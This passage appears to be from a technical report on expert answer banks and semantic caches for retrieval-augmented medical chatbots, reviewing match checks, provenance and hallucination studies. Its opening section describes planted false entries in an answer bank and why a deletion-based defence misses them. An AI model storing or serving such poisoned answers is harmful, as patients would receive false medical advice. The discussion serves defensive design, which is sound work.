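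### What the defence can't catch

In a bank, the person who adds an entry often writes both the question and the answer. An attacker with that access can store a false answer under an ordinary question, with no added text for Deletion Gain to find. The defence is therefore much less useful for a bank than for a cache, unless the bank stores answers that a language model wrote in response to users' questions.

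A trusted expert's mistake passes for the same reason, and it can do as much damage as an attack. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested false entries without any attacker, using short FAQ-style texts based on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A model with 8 billion parameters answered 98.6 percent of the questions correctly with accurate entries and 27 percent with entries containing false facts, which was worse than the 42.3 percent it answered correctly with no entries. In the test with false facts, the search returned only corrupted texts, much as a bank would if its only entry on a subject were wrong.

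The defence also misses errors the language model makes without an attack. If the model answers a plain question wrongly, the cache stores the mistake, and the question contains nothing unusual for the defence to detect.

The defence also doesn't reliably catch ordinary near misses. Zhang and colleagues ran it on real queries with no planted entries. Their figures imply that among chatbot prompts it rejected about 35 percent of the wrong matches and 5 percent of the right ones. It didn't help with web searches, where it rejected about 3 percent of the wrong matches and 5 percent of the right ones.

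### Provenance and review

Since the text of an entry may give no sign that it is false, a bank's owner also needs to know where the entry came from. A provenance record lists who wrote the question and the answer, who approved them, which source they relied on, and every later change. The record can't show that an answer is right, but a hospital that discovers one false entry can use it to find and suspend everything else from the same account. If the hospital also logs which entries the generator received for each reply, it can contact the patients who may have had the wrong advice.

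If the owner notices a bad reply before finding the planted entry, they can look for the cause by running the question again without the suspected entry. Dahal and Xiong did this for 46 replies in which the false answer had appeared only after they planted a passage. Removing the passage eliminated the false answer in 45 of them. A system that retrieves three entries would need only three extra runs to test them all.

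An expert should review each entry before it can match anyone's question. One approval may be enough for advice about parking, but a second expert could check doses and other instructions that might cause harm. A second check might have caught the extra digit in the telephone number that the Bangalore surgeon approved.

If a system saves its own replies as new entries, each one should record the entries it drew on. Otherwise, the owner could delete a planted answer and leave copies of it in the bank.

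## Checks between retrieval and the reply

Reviewing entries keeps false answers out of a bank, but a true answer can still go to the wrong patient. To prevent this, a system can check each match before replying. Deletion Gain, the defence against planted entries, adds almost no delay. Zhang and colleagues point out that having a language model read each match adds a model call, and a doctor's review may take hours. It makes sense to run the faster checks first and save the slower ones for matches still in doubt.

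### Reading the two questions together

A reranker can compare "before" in one question with "after" in the other because its representation of each word depends on every other word in both texts. The system runs the reranker once per candidate, sorts the candidates by score and drops those below a threshold.

Rerankers read the new question and the stored one together, but none of the ten that Baral and colleagues tested improved on the best embedding model. This may be because developers train many rerankers to find relevant texts, and advice on washing hair before surgery is relevant to a question about washing it afterwards without answering it.

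A language model can do the same job by reading both questions and answering yes or no. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Query Similarity*, tested a filter of this kind called Cache-Me in 13,911 trials, drawn repeatedly from 3,225 pairs of old and new requests. A similarity threshold of 0.95 alone accepted 5,588 stored answers, of which 340 were wrong for the new request. Adding the filter reduced the wrong answers to 223 and kept all 5,248 right ones.

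The filter had access to neither the stored answer nor the conversation around each request, which probably explains many of the remaining errors. For the same reason, it would miss a wrong stored answer, such as the Matterhorn.

### Question entailment

Checking whether a stored question matches a new one requires a definition of a match. *Enhancing Reliability in Community Question Answering with an Expert-Oriented RAG System* (Aftabi and Farzi, 2026) uses question entailment, under which a stored question matches if every valid answer to it also answers the new question, completely or in part.

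Whether a stored answer settles a new question can depend on which question is stored and which is new. Suppose a patient asks "Can I wash my hair three days after surgery?" and the stored question is "When can I wash my hair after surgery?" Any valid answer to the stored question also answers the patient's. If the two questions were swapped, the stored answer might be "No, not yet", which gives only part of what the new patient wants to know. Cosine similarity is the same whichever question is stored, so it can't capture this difference.

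Aftabi and Farzi's system answers questions on Stack Exchange, a group of community question sites. It retrieves the 50 most similar questions from an archive of about 248,000. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, then compares each retrieved question with the new one and outputs "positive" or "negative". The model also receives a list of topics inferred from the user's last ten questions, which can help when a short question has an unclear subject. GPT-4o combines the accepted answers to the top three positive questions into a reply.

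The table gives results on 2,000 test pairs, in percent.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without training on the task | 82.1 | 99.3 | 65.0 |
| ReQuEST, a much smaller purpose-built model | 95.0 | 94.3 | 96.0 |
| Llama 2 trained on the task, questions only | 95.0 | 98.3 | 91.7 |
| The same with the user's topics | 96.6 | 98.4 | 94.9 |

Training on the task evidently matters more than model size, since the small model did as well as Llama 2 when neither had the user's topics.

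These scores would probably be lower in use. The figures imply that about half the test pairs were real matches and that the best classifier wrongly accepted about 1.6 percent of the others. If it checked 50 candidates and only one fit, it should accept that one 95 percent of the time, but it would also accept an average of about 0.8 of the other 49, so nearly half of the accepted entries would be wrong. That share could be higher if the 49 resemble the new question more closely than the test's non-matching pairs resembled each other.

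Two human experts compared replies to 74 questions. They chose the system with user topics as best 52 percent of the time, the version without topics 8.8 percent, and GPT-4o without retrieval 39.9 percent. But six AI evaluators scored GPT-4o highest overall. Both versions of the system appear to include an entailment check, so the comparison tests the user topics rather than the check. The 1.6-point improvement in the classifier's accuracy also seems too small to explain such a large difference in the replies.

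Checking 50 pairs one after another took 18 seconds, or 0.36 seconds per pair, and Aftabi and Farzi suggest running the checks in parallel.

Entailment is looser than validity because it accepts partial answers. That suits a generator that combines several entries, but not a system that returns one entry unchanged. The definition also assumes that the bank holds a valid answer to the stored question. If the bank's answer is outdated, or was right only for a patient with a stitch, the pair of questions still passes.

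### SafeCache and the conditions behind an answer

SafeCache, the system that Pan and colleagues designed, checks the stored answer as well as the question. Fixed rules extract the conditions that the answer depends on, such as who it concerns, what permission that person has and what date applies. Other rules extract the corresponding facts from the new request and its context. For each of the answer's M conditions, SafeCache finds the highest similarity to any fact in the new request, aᵢ, and the second highest, bᵢ. It then computes

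mismatch = (1/M) Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ)

uncertainty = 1 − (1/M) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Mismatch is high when the new request doesn't support the conditions. Uncertainty is high when the best match for a condition is weak or barely better than the next one.

Suppose the bank holds "When can I wash my hair after cataract surgery?" and a patient asks when to wash it before surgery. Suppose also that the hospital has added its own rules for surgery, which the published rules don't cover. The similarity scores in this example are invented.

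| Condition of the stored answer | Closest fact in the new question | aᵢ | bᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation: cataract | Operation: cataract | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Activity: washing hair | Activity: washing hair | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Time: after the operation | Time: before the operation | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The mismatch is (0 + 0 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.10, and the uncertainty is 1 − (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.20. If the hospital allows direct reuse up to a mismatch of 0.15 and an uncertainty of 0.30, the wrong answer passes both tests, because averaging lets two perfect matches offset the mismatch that matters.

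SafeCache therefore looks for explicit contradictions separately. "Before" and "after" are incompatible values of the same condition, so it can't reuse the answer directly, however good the averages are. The questions' similarity of 0.97 is high enough to send the match to a verifier, a language model that reads both questions, both contexts and the stored answer. It replies "valid", "invalid" or "uncertain", and only "valid" allows reuse. Here it should reply "invalid", and the cache would generate a new answer. (The full system also adjusts the mismatch using labelled examples, which this case leaves out.)

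Suppose a patient asks about washing *after* surgery, and the entry records a fourth condition, "had a stitch". Her question doesn't mention stitches, so that condition has a best match of 0.10. The mismatch rises to 0.90 / 4, or about 0.23, which is too high for direct reuse. Her question doesn't contradict the entry, and the verifier should return "uncertain". If the doctor never recorded the stitch, the mismatch is 0 and the patient gets the answer immediately.

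The next table gives results from the 13,911 trials, scaled to 1,000 requests. About half of the stored answers were valid for the new request.

| Check | Right answers reused | Wrong answers reused | Left for a slower route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.70 | 424 | 113 | 463 |
| At least 0.90 | 388 | 45 | 568 |
| At least 0.95 | 377 | 24 | 598 |
| At least 0.95, plus the Cache-Me filter | 377 | 16 | 607 |
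| At least 0.99 | 376 | 3.2 | 621 |
| SafeCache, verifier limited to 30% of requests | 392 | 1.5 | 606 |
| SafeCache, verifier limited to 16% of requests | 356 | 0.6 | 643 |

With the larger verifier limit, SafeCache reused more right answers than a threshold of 0.99 did, and fewer than half as many wrong ones. Its rules take very little time, and a verifier call costs about 6 percent as much as a fresh answer.

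The contradiction rules often flag matches that are safe to reuse (3,169 of the 9,729 flagged), so a contradiction blocks only direct reuse. With the smaller verifier limit, the verifier approved 1,656 of those safe matches, but it also approved all nine wrong answers that the system reused.

The test favours SafeCache because the changes that made stored answers invalid are the kinds its five categories of rules cover. The valid pairs also seem unusually easy. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 lost only 13 of 5,248 right answers, so most of the stored requests in those pairs must have been worded almost the same as the new ones. A hospital's patients vary their wording much more. SafeCache compares conditions by the words they share, so it would treat "head bath" and "washing hair" as a mismatch unless someone wrote a rule linking them.

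### Checking the answer against current documents

None of these checks would reveal that the hospital has since changed its advice. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adds a fresh document search for this purpose. The system reuses a stored answer only if it meets four conditions:

- The two questions are similar enough.
- The fresh search finds largely the same passages as the search behind the old answer.
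- Those shared passages haven't changed version.
- At least 60 percent of the answer's content words appear in the fresh passages.

If any condition fails, the language model writes a new answer.

Shah's main error measure is the unsafe-served rate, which is wrong answers served from the cache as a share of all questions. On mtRAG, a set of multi-turn conversations, the rate fell from 26–52 percent with an ordinary semantic cache to 1–10 percent. These ranges exclude one test, described below, in which neither system recorded an error. The table gives all figures as percentages, with the ordinary cache first.

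| New question | Answered from the cache | Unsafe-served rate | Cached answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 29 → 12 | 26 → 10 | 88 → 87 |
| Paraphrase | 30 → 12 | 26 → 7 | 85 → 54 |
| Repeat after the documents changed | 56.5 → 2.0 | 51.5 → 1.5 | 91 → 75 |

The unsafe-served rate fell largely because the system reused far fewer answers. Most of the answers it still reused were wrong, and it was only 7 percent faster than a system with no cache. Pan and colleagues' adaptation of the method reused answers even less often in their own test, with 67 reused in 13,911 trials.

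Shah attributes the remaining errors to conversations in which the same words come to refer to something else, but that can't explain all of them, since 88 percent of cached answers were wrong even for exact repeats. Many must have been wrong, or marked wrong, when the model first wrote them. The scoring was strict for long answers, because an answer had to either share a substantial number of words with a reference answer or copy it exactly. The unsafe-served rate doesn't count errors in fresh answers, so it falls whenever the system rejects a wrong cached answer, even if the new one is just as bad.

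The test also included near misses, but it recorded no wrong answers for them, even with the ordinary cache, which answered 67 percent of them from storage. Shah chose those questions to need different source documents, so the scoring probably missed the errors.

Nearly all the benefit came from the word check. Removing it raised the unsafe-served rate by about 12 points, while removing the check on versions or on shared passages changed the rate by 0.1 point at most. But counting words is a crude measure of support because it misses paraphrases. Suppose the stored answer is "Avoid head baths for two weeks" and the hospital's leaflet advises patients not to wash their hair for fourteen days. The two mean the same but share no content words, so the system rejects the answer. Shah acknowledges this weakness and considers it safe, because the model then writes a new answer.

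Shared words can also hide a conflict. "Wash your hair the evening before surgery" has five content words, and four of them appear in "Do not wash your hair on the evening after surgery". The support score is 0.8, so the stored answer passes the check.

In an expert bank, this check could catch advice that no longer agrees with a revised leaflet. But it would also reject many of the bank's most useful entries, the ones where an expert answered a question that no document covers.

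### Checking after the reply

A check that is too slow to run while a user waits can run afterwards and help later users. In *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Krites, a system designed at Apple. It has a fixed store of vetted answers, much like an expert bank, and an ordinary cache that fills up during use. If a question falls just short of the similarity threshold for a vetted answer, the user gets the system's normal response. In the background, a language model judges whether the vetted answer would have answered the question. If so, the system saves that answer in the ordinary cache under the new wording.

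A patient who asks about a "head bath" might therefore have to wait for a nurse, while the next patient to use those words gets the doctor's approved answer at once.

In simulations, Krites raised the share of requests that received vetted answers from 8.2 to 19.4 percent for chatbot prompts and from 2.2 to 8.6 percent for web searches. The simulations used the benchmark's labels in place of a judge, so these are best-case figures. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human decisions on 99 of 100 borderline pairs, though a sample of 100 can't rule out a true disagreement rate of around 5 percent.

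Singh and colleagues give an upper bound on the errors that Krites adds:

added error rate ≤ ε × p

Here ε is the share of judged pairs that the judge wrongly approves, and p is the share of requests answered from newly approved matches. If ε is 1 percent and p is 10 percent, the bound is 0.1 percent of all requests.

This holds only if ε means the share of *approvals* that are wrong. Suppose the judge sees 1,000 pairs, of which 20 are real matches. If it approves all 20 and wrongly approves another 10, its false approvals are 1 percent of the pairs judged but a third of the approvals. If all approved matches are equally popular, the errors added are 3.3 percent of requests, not 0.1 percent. The simulations sent every question below the threshold to the judge, including those with very poor matches, so real matches could easily be this rare. A hospital should have someone check a sample of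 the approvals.

### When no entry passes

If a system rejects every stored entry, it can search a document collection instead. Agrawal, Gummuluri and Spera (2024), in *Beyond-RAG*, describe a system that does this for call-centre staff. During a call, it suggests three questions from the company's FAQ bank and three that a language model has written from the conversation. If the staff member picks a stored question, the system shows the stored answer. If they pick a new one, it searches the company's documents and generates an answer. The staff member's choice also serves as a check on the match, because they have heard the customer. Matching by embeddings took under 0.6 seconds, compared with 2 to 4 seconds for the small language model the researchers chose and at least 5 for a large one. The researchers had not yet measured how often staff picked each kind of question.

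A clarifying question is more useful when the right entry depends on something the user hasn't mentioned. If one entry applies to patients who had a stitch and another to those who didn't, the system can ask "Did you have a stitch?" A check like SafeCache's could help the system choose what to ask by finding conditions in a stored entry that the new question doesn't mention.

A system that asks users for missing details must also be able to use their answers. Sachdeva and colleagues found that 22 percent of the Bangalore chatbot's "I don't know" replies followed unclear or incomplete questions. The experts often asked for the missing details, such as a patient's identification number. But the chatbot couldn't handle conversations over several turns, so patients who supplied the details got "I don't know" again.

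Abstaining avoids a wrong answer from the bank, but the patient may find one elsewhere. In the chatbot's pilot study, Ramjee and colleagues found that people who received "I don't know" turned to Google, friends and family. Some wanted a tentative reply instead. One attendant, who had asked whether the operation would use general or local anaesthesia, suggested a reply that would have been useful and still honest about its limits: nearly all cataract operations at the hospital use local anaesthesia.

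The last option is to ask an expert, whose answer can join the bank after review. The Bangalore chatbot sends every medical or logistical question to an expert, whether or not it found an answer. It replies to the patient at once and marks the reply with a question mark to show that nobody has checked it. The question mark changes to a green tick if the expert approves the reply, or to a red cross if the patient should wait for a correction. Ramjee and colleagues considered withholding replies until an expert had checked them, but hospital staff thought that patients would telephone repeatedly or search online.

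If the expert hasn't responded after three hours, the question also goes to a second expert. After six hours, both get a reminder, and lists of overdue questions go out at 8 am, noon and 4 pm. In the pilot, the chatbot replied in 12 seconds on average and the experts in 163 minutes. The second expert handled 37.5 percent of the checks. In the larger trial, the experts took 160 minutes on average, and 52 percent of medical questions and 69 percent of logistical ones went to the second expert.

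Almost all of that time was spent waiting. One doctor in the pilot said that a question took only 15 to 20 seconds to answer, and in the larger trial corrections arrived on average 1.6 minutes after an expert marked a reply as wrong. Surgeons rarely look at their phones on operating days. The second expert also tended to give more general answers, because they may never have met the patient. For some questions, even the usual wait was too long. One attendant, whose relative needed eye drops every two hours, pointed out that an answer after two hours would come too late to help.

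### How strict to make the checks

In Pan and colleagues' trials, stricter settings prevented wrong answers but also lost right ones. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 prevented 296 wrong answers and lost 13 right ones, so the higher threshold is an easy choice. Lowering SafeCache's verifier limit from 30 to 16 percent prevented only 12 wrong answers and lost 498 right ones, or about 42 for each error prevented.

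A hospital that considers a wrong instruction 19 times as bad as an unnecessary call to a nurse should therefore keep the higher limit. The lower limit would send about 37 more questions per 1,000 to a slower route. If doctors answered them in 20 seconds each, they would spend only 12 minutes in total, but each patient might wait more than two and a half hours. If a document search could answer the same questions reliably in a few seconds, each lost match would matter much less, and the hospital could use the lower limit.

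## Does retrieval reduce unsupported answers?

Developers often add retrieval because they expect a language model to invent less when it has text to draw on. Shuster and colleagues reported in 2021 that retrieval substantially reduced the invented facts human evaluators found in chatbots' replies. Most later studies also found a reduction, but the results range from about a tenfold reduction to none, and few of them tested a bank of past answers. The results depend heavily on how researchers count unsupported claims and on whether the texts searched contained the answer.

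### Counting unsupported claims

A long reply may contain a dozen claims, and its sources may support only some of them, so *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks claims one at a time. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three replies. The model under test is told to cite sources for its factual claims.

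For the first three subjects, a second language model acts as judge. It picks out claims that come with a citation, searches the web for the source and reads the full text where it can. It then decides two things:

- Reference: does the cited source exist?
- Content: does the source support the claim?

A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either test, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. Programming replies seldom cite sources, so the judge instead marks a whole reply as hallucinated if it contains an invented package, import or function.

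In one example, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions, for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the test's questions must have answers that don't change over time. Checking that the paper exists would not reveal this error. Similarly, a hospital's chatbot could link to a real entry that tells patients to wait ten days before washing their hair, but add advice about baby shampoo that no doctor gave.

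To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5 percent of reference decisions and 92.5 percent of content decisions. The judge agreed with their joint labels on 97 percent of reference decisions and 88 percent of content decisions. It was therefore wrong on about one content decision in eight. That is tolerable when a rate falls from 84 to 30 percent, but it makes differences of a few points between systems hard to trust.

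The rate per claim can also be much lower than the rate per reply. If 30 percent of claims are unsupported and each reply makes five, about 83 percent of replies (1 − 0.7⁵) would contain at least one unsupported claim, assuming that the errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share would be lower, but still well above 30 percent unless the clustering were extreme. The Bangalore trial's hallucination rate of 0.25 percent is a share of messages, so it is not directly comparable with a rate per claim.

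### What web search changed

Fan and colleagues tested two leading models of late 2025 with and without web search. The table gives their hallucination rates in percent, first without search and then with it.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 → 33.0 | 33.5 → 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 → 29.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 → 29.2 | 74.0 → 48.8 |
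| Programming | 25.7 → 29.0 | 32.2 → 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 → 30.2 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Part of the improvement comes from better citations rather than more accurate claims, because a model without search has to cite from memory, and a true claim attached to the wrong source counts as a hallucination. The rates without search therefore don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false.

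For research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. A claim can fail both tests, so the columns overlap.

| Model | Reference failures, without → with search (%) | Content failures, without → with search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 → 7.0 | 83.9 → 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 → 6.4 | 73.8 → 51.6 |

Search removed about 80 percent of the reference failures for both models but only 30 percent of GPT-5.2's content failures. Even with search, at least 45 percent of GPT-5.2's claims cited a source that passed the reference test but did not support the claim. A reader who saw working links throughout the reply would have little reason to suspect this.

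One cause may be that the models cited research papers they had not read in full. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from their search results. Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, and Fan and colleagues think this difference likely explains the gap between the two models. An expert bank shouldn't have the problem of unread sources, because its generator receives the whole entry, usually a few sentences long, in its prompt.

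Another cause does apply when a chatbot uses the bank in a conversation. The model's input includes its earlier replies, so it can repeat their mistakes. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose in later replies, and 3 to 20 percent of the wrong references in a model's first reply appeared again later. A chatbot that told a patient the wrong waiting time might repeat it two questions later, even if the search has by then found the right entry.

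Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about artworks and papers that were obscure or made up. The models were more likely to abstain on the made-up ones and to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess. A model would probably also guess about a surgeon's own rule on washing hair, because its training data includes a great deal about cataract aftercare in general and nothing about this rule.

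Newer models have since replaced both models in the tables and probably have lower rates. GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8 percent without search or reasoning, compared with 71.8 percent for GPT-5, the model it replaced.

### Legal research

Legal databases are more like an expert bank than the open web is, because professional editors select and maintain their contents. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools that search such databases. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries in 2024, so a carefully maintained collection did not by itself prevent hallucination.

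Four-fifths of HALLUHARD's legal questions come from that study, so the newer results partly update the earlier ones. The two aren't directly comparable, because Fan and colleagues tested general models with web search and counted claims rather than queries. Search lowered Claude's rate on legal questions by 12 percentage points and raised GPT-5.2's by 2. The rise may well be noise, since GPT-5.2's rate without search varied between 25.7 and 33.5 percent depending on how much it reasoned.

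One reason search helped so much less in law than in medicine may be that many legal questions require the model to apply a rule, not just find it. In one question, a mechanic accused of assault calls a witness to testify that the mechanic had planned to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the model must decide whether the court may hear this. A search can find the rule on such testimony, but the model still has to apply it to the mechanic's case. A model answering from a bank of past answers has a similar task whenever a patient's circumstances differ from those in the retrieved entry.

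### Medical studies

A 2025 meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright gives the broadest medical estimate, pooling studies that compared language models with and without retrieval. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) cites the pooled result as an odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53).

The odds of a right answer are its chance divided by the chance of a wrong one. If a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, its odds are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying these odds by 1.35 gives 2.03, so the model would answer 2.03 / 3.03, or 67 percent, correctly. The ends of the confidence interval give 64 and 70 percent. A model that already answers 90 percent correctly would reach only 92 percent. These conversions are a rough guide because the pooled studies covered different clinical tasks.

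Individual results from older models are similar. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which retrieval raised accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions from 73.4 to 80.0 percent for GPT-4 and from 60.7 to 71.6 percent for GPT-3.5. These gains correspond to odds ratios of about 1.4 and 1.6. But multiple-choice tests don't measure whether a model would add unsupported claims when writing a full reply.

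Vollmer and colleagues examined full replies. They wrote 50 questions from a German guideline on mouth cancer and put them to five models, each with and without passages retrieved from the guideline. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each reply with an answer taken from the guideline, without being told whether the reply used retrieval. It marked a reply as hallucinated if the reply contradicted that answer or established knowledge, or made up specific details.

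| Model | Replies with a hallucination, without → with retrieval (%) | Accuracy from 1 to 5, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26 → 2 | 4.08 → 4.44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36 → 4 | 3.40 → 4.34 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64 → 4 | 3.52 → 4.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58 → 6 | 3.62 → 4.34 |
| GPT-5 | 28 → 4 | 4.18 → 4.48 |

On average, hallucinated replies fell from 42 to 4 percent. The odds ratio for a reply without hallucinations is about 17, far higher than the meta-analysis's 1.35. The two odds ratios measure different outcomes, and the conditions here were also unusually good. Every question had an answer in the guideline, and the search had 92 percent recall of the right sections in its top five passages. When the researchers skipped the search and gave DeepSeek the right section directly, the judge found no hallucinations.

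Accuracy improved less consistently. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5, the two strongest models, were not statistically significant, perhaps because these models had less room to improve.

The same study shows how much the measured hallucination rate depends on who or what assesses the replies. In an earlier round, three surgeons found hallucinations in only 1.3 percent of Mistral's replies without retrieval, but in 7.3 percent of replies from a version of GPT-5 that could search the guideline. Those results alone might have suggested that retrieval did nothing to prevent hallucinations. The automated judge later found hallucinations in 36 percent of Mistral's replies without retrieval. In a later round with revised procedures, the surgeons found hallucinations in 16.5 percent of replies overall, and the judge found them in 18.2 percent. Vollmer and colleagues consider the judge's figures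 to replace the early ones.

Expectations may have influenced the surgeons' ratings too. Even after the researchers removed citations from the replies, the surgeons could tell with 98.5 percent accuracy which ones had used the guideline. The judge wasn't trained to match anyone's ratings, but its close agreement with the surgeons doesn't prove that it was free of the same bias. Reply length seems unlikely to be the main explanation for the reduction in hallucinations. Retrieval shortened the average reply from 484 to 264 words, which left less room for mistakes, but most of the reduction remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

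Other medical tests have been less favourable. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* tested ten models on an American guideline about preventing a heart infection. The expected gain from retrieval was not statistically significant, so the effect may have been small or absent.

Retrieval may reduce unsupported claims but make answers slightly less accurate. Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, studied long answers to the public's questions about eye health. With retrieval, the score for backing claims with evidence rose from about 1.9 to 2.5, but the score for accuracy fell from about 3.5 to 3.2.

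Few medical studies measure enough to show such a trade-off. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, reviews 157 studies of language models with retrieval in health care, found through searches up to May 2026.

| What the study did | Studies | Share of the 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated the search separately from the reply | 47 | 30% |
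| Checked whether the sources supported the reply | 41 | 26% |
| Verified the evidence in fine detail | 22 | 14% |
| Evaluated safety formally | 45 | 29% |
| Tested the system in or near real clinical work | 17 | 11% |

Three-quarters of the studies did not check whether answers were supported, so most of this literature provides no direct evidence on whether retrieval reduces unsupported answers. Human evaluation was common, but only 26 of the 94 studies that used it reported how well the evaluators agreed.

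### Searching prepared answers before documents

Two recent studies come closer to the design of an expert bank, though both measured correct answers and neither counted unsupported claims.

*An Efficient Approach for Answering Not Readily Attainable Questions for RAG-based Applications* (Chen, Heumann and Aßenmacher, 2026) describes a system that checks a bank of stored answers before running an ordinary document search. When the document search leads to a wrong answer, someone prepares the right one and adds it to the bank with its question. For each new question, a language model reads a numbered list of the stored questions and returns the number of one with the same meaning, or −1 if it finds none. If there is a match, the system shows the stored answer unchanged, so the generator cannot add anything to it. Otherwise, the system searches the documents.

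The researchers compared the two methods using questions and answers that language models wrote from computing documents and financial news. They tested the bank with the stored questions and rewordings of them. The table gives the percentage answered correctly.

| Method | Computing documents | Financial news |
|---|---|---|
| Document search only | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| Bank only | 97.2 | 82.9 |
| Bank first, then documents for every question the bank got wrong | 99.4 | 97.2 |

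The last row is a best case because it assumes the system can detect every wrong answer from the bank. In practice, the system uses the documents only if the model returns −1. On financial news, the bank failed on 17 percent of questions. The real system would also score 97.2 percent if the model returned −1 for all of these, but only 82.9 percent if they were all false hits, where the user receives a wrong stored answer. The paper doesn't report how many failures were of each kind, so the real score could be anywhere between the two.

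For every test question, the bank also held a stored question with the same meaning. The documents contained the answers too, which makes the comparison fairer, but the scoring differed. The bank only had to return the right number, while a language model graded the written answers from the document search.

Retrieval may become less accurate as a bank grows. In a separate test, GPT-4o chose the right question from 300 stored ones 93.7 percent of the time, reading the list in blocks of 150. With 1,500 stored questions, its accuracy fell to 89.4 percent. Chen, Heumann and Aßenmacher attribute the drop to a growing number of questions with similar but not identical meanings. When GPT-4o read 300 questions at once instead of 30 at a time, its accuracy rose from 88.1 to 95.5 percent, probably because it could compare similar questions directly before choosing one.

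### Whether a correction reaches the next question

The value of a bank depends on an expert's correction also helping people who word the question differently. Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this with a system called PatchRAG. Each of its entries contains a question, a corrected answer and a passage of evidence. For a new question q, the score of entry i is

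Sᵢ(q) = λ cos(q, qᵢ) + (1 − λ) cos(q, cᵢ)

where qᵢ is the stored question, cᵢ is the passage, and the cosines compare their embeddings. Bang and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so an entry with a question similarity of 0.90 and a passage similarity of 0.60 scores 0.75. The generator, Llama 3 8B, receives the best entries together with their passages.

They measured performance on three sets of general-knowledge questions before and after adding corrections. The scores for the first two sets are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. The score for the third, HotpotQA, gives partial credit for words shared with the reference.

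| Question set | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 36.2 | 49.8 |
| TriviaQA | 76.8 | 83.9 |
| HotpotQA | 44.8 | 53.2 |

The average gain was 9.7 points. Training the generator on the same corrections produced about half that gain and took longer to work. Matching new questions with stored questions was essential. On HotpotQA, a version that matched only questions gained 21 points from the corrections, while one that matched only passages hardly improved.

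No experts took part, however. GPT-4 created each "expert correction" by paraphrasing a test question and answering the paraphrase using the evidence for that question. Bang and colleagues argue that this doesn't leak the test answers, because GPT-4 wrote the corrections without using the reference labels. But the bank contained a close paraphrase of every test question, with an answer. The experiment shows that the system can apply a correction to a reworded question, but it doesn't test whether the system also applies corrections to questions they shouldn't affect. For example, a new rule about washing hair after surgery could wrongly change the advice given to patients before surgery.

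The researchers tested flawed corrections. When a quarter of the entries contained a wrong answer, scores were at most about 3 points lower than in the same setup without errors. Storing both a right and a wrong correction for the same question did more damage. On HotpotQA, it lowered the score to 42.4, below the 44.8 the system achieved before any corrections. Vague explanations also did worse than no corrections on that dataset, with a score of 39.8. These results favour writing short, explicit entries and checking them for contradictions, which a hospital can do before it buys a better model.

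### What carries over to an expert bank

The studies with the largest or clearest gains all made sure that the system could find an answer.

| Evidence | Did the searched texts contain the answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues | Yes, for every question | Hallucinated replies fell from 42% to 4% |
| Chen, Heumann and Aßenmacher | Yes, for every question | The bank gave 83–97% correct answers |
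| Bang and colleagues | Yes, in a paraphrased entry | The average score rose by 9.7 points |
| Fan and colleagues | Not guaranteed | Average hallucination rates fell from 54–60% to 30–38% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Not guaranteed | Tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17–33% of queries |

The banking FAQ experiments belong with the first group, since their preloaded cache held a right answer to every test question. A real bank has gaps, so its overall rate of bad replies depends on its coverage. If c is the coverage, a the rate of bad replies when the bank holds a valid answer and b the rate when it doesn't, the overall rate is

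u = ca + (1 − c)b

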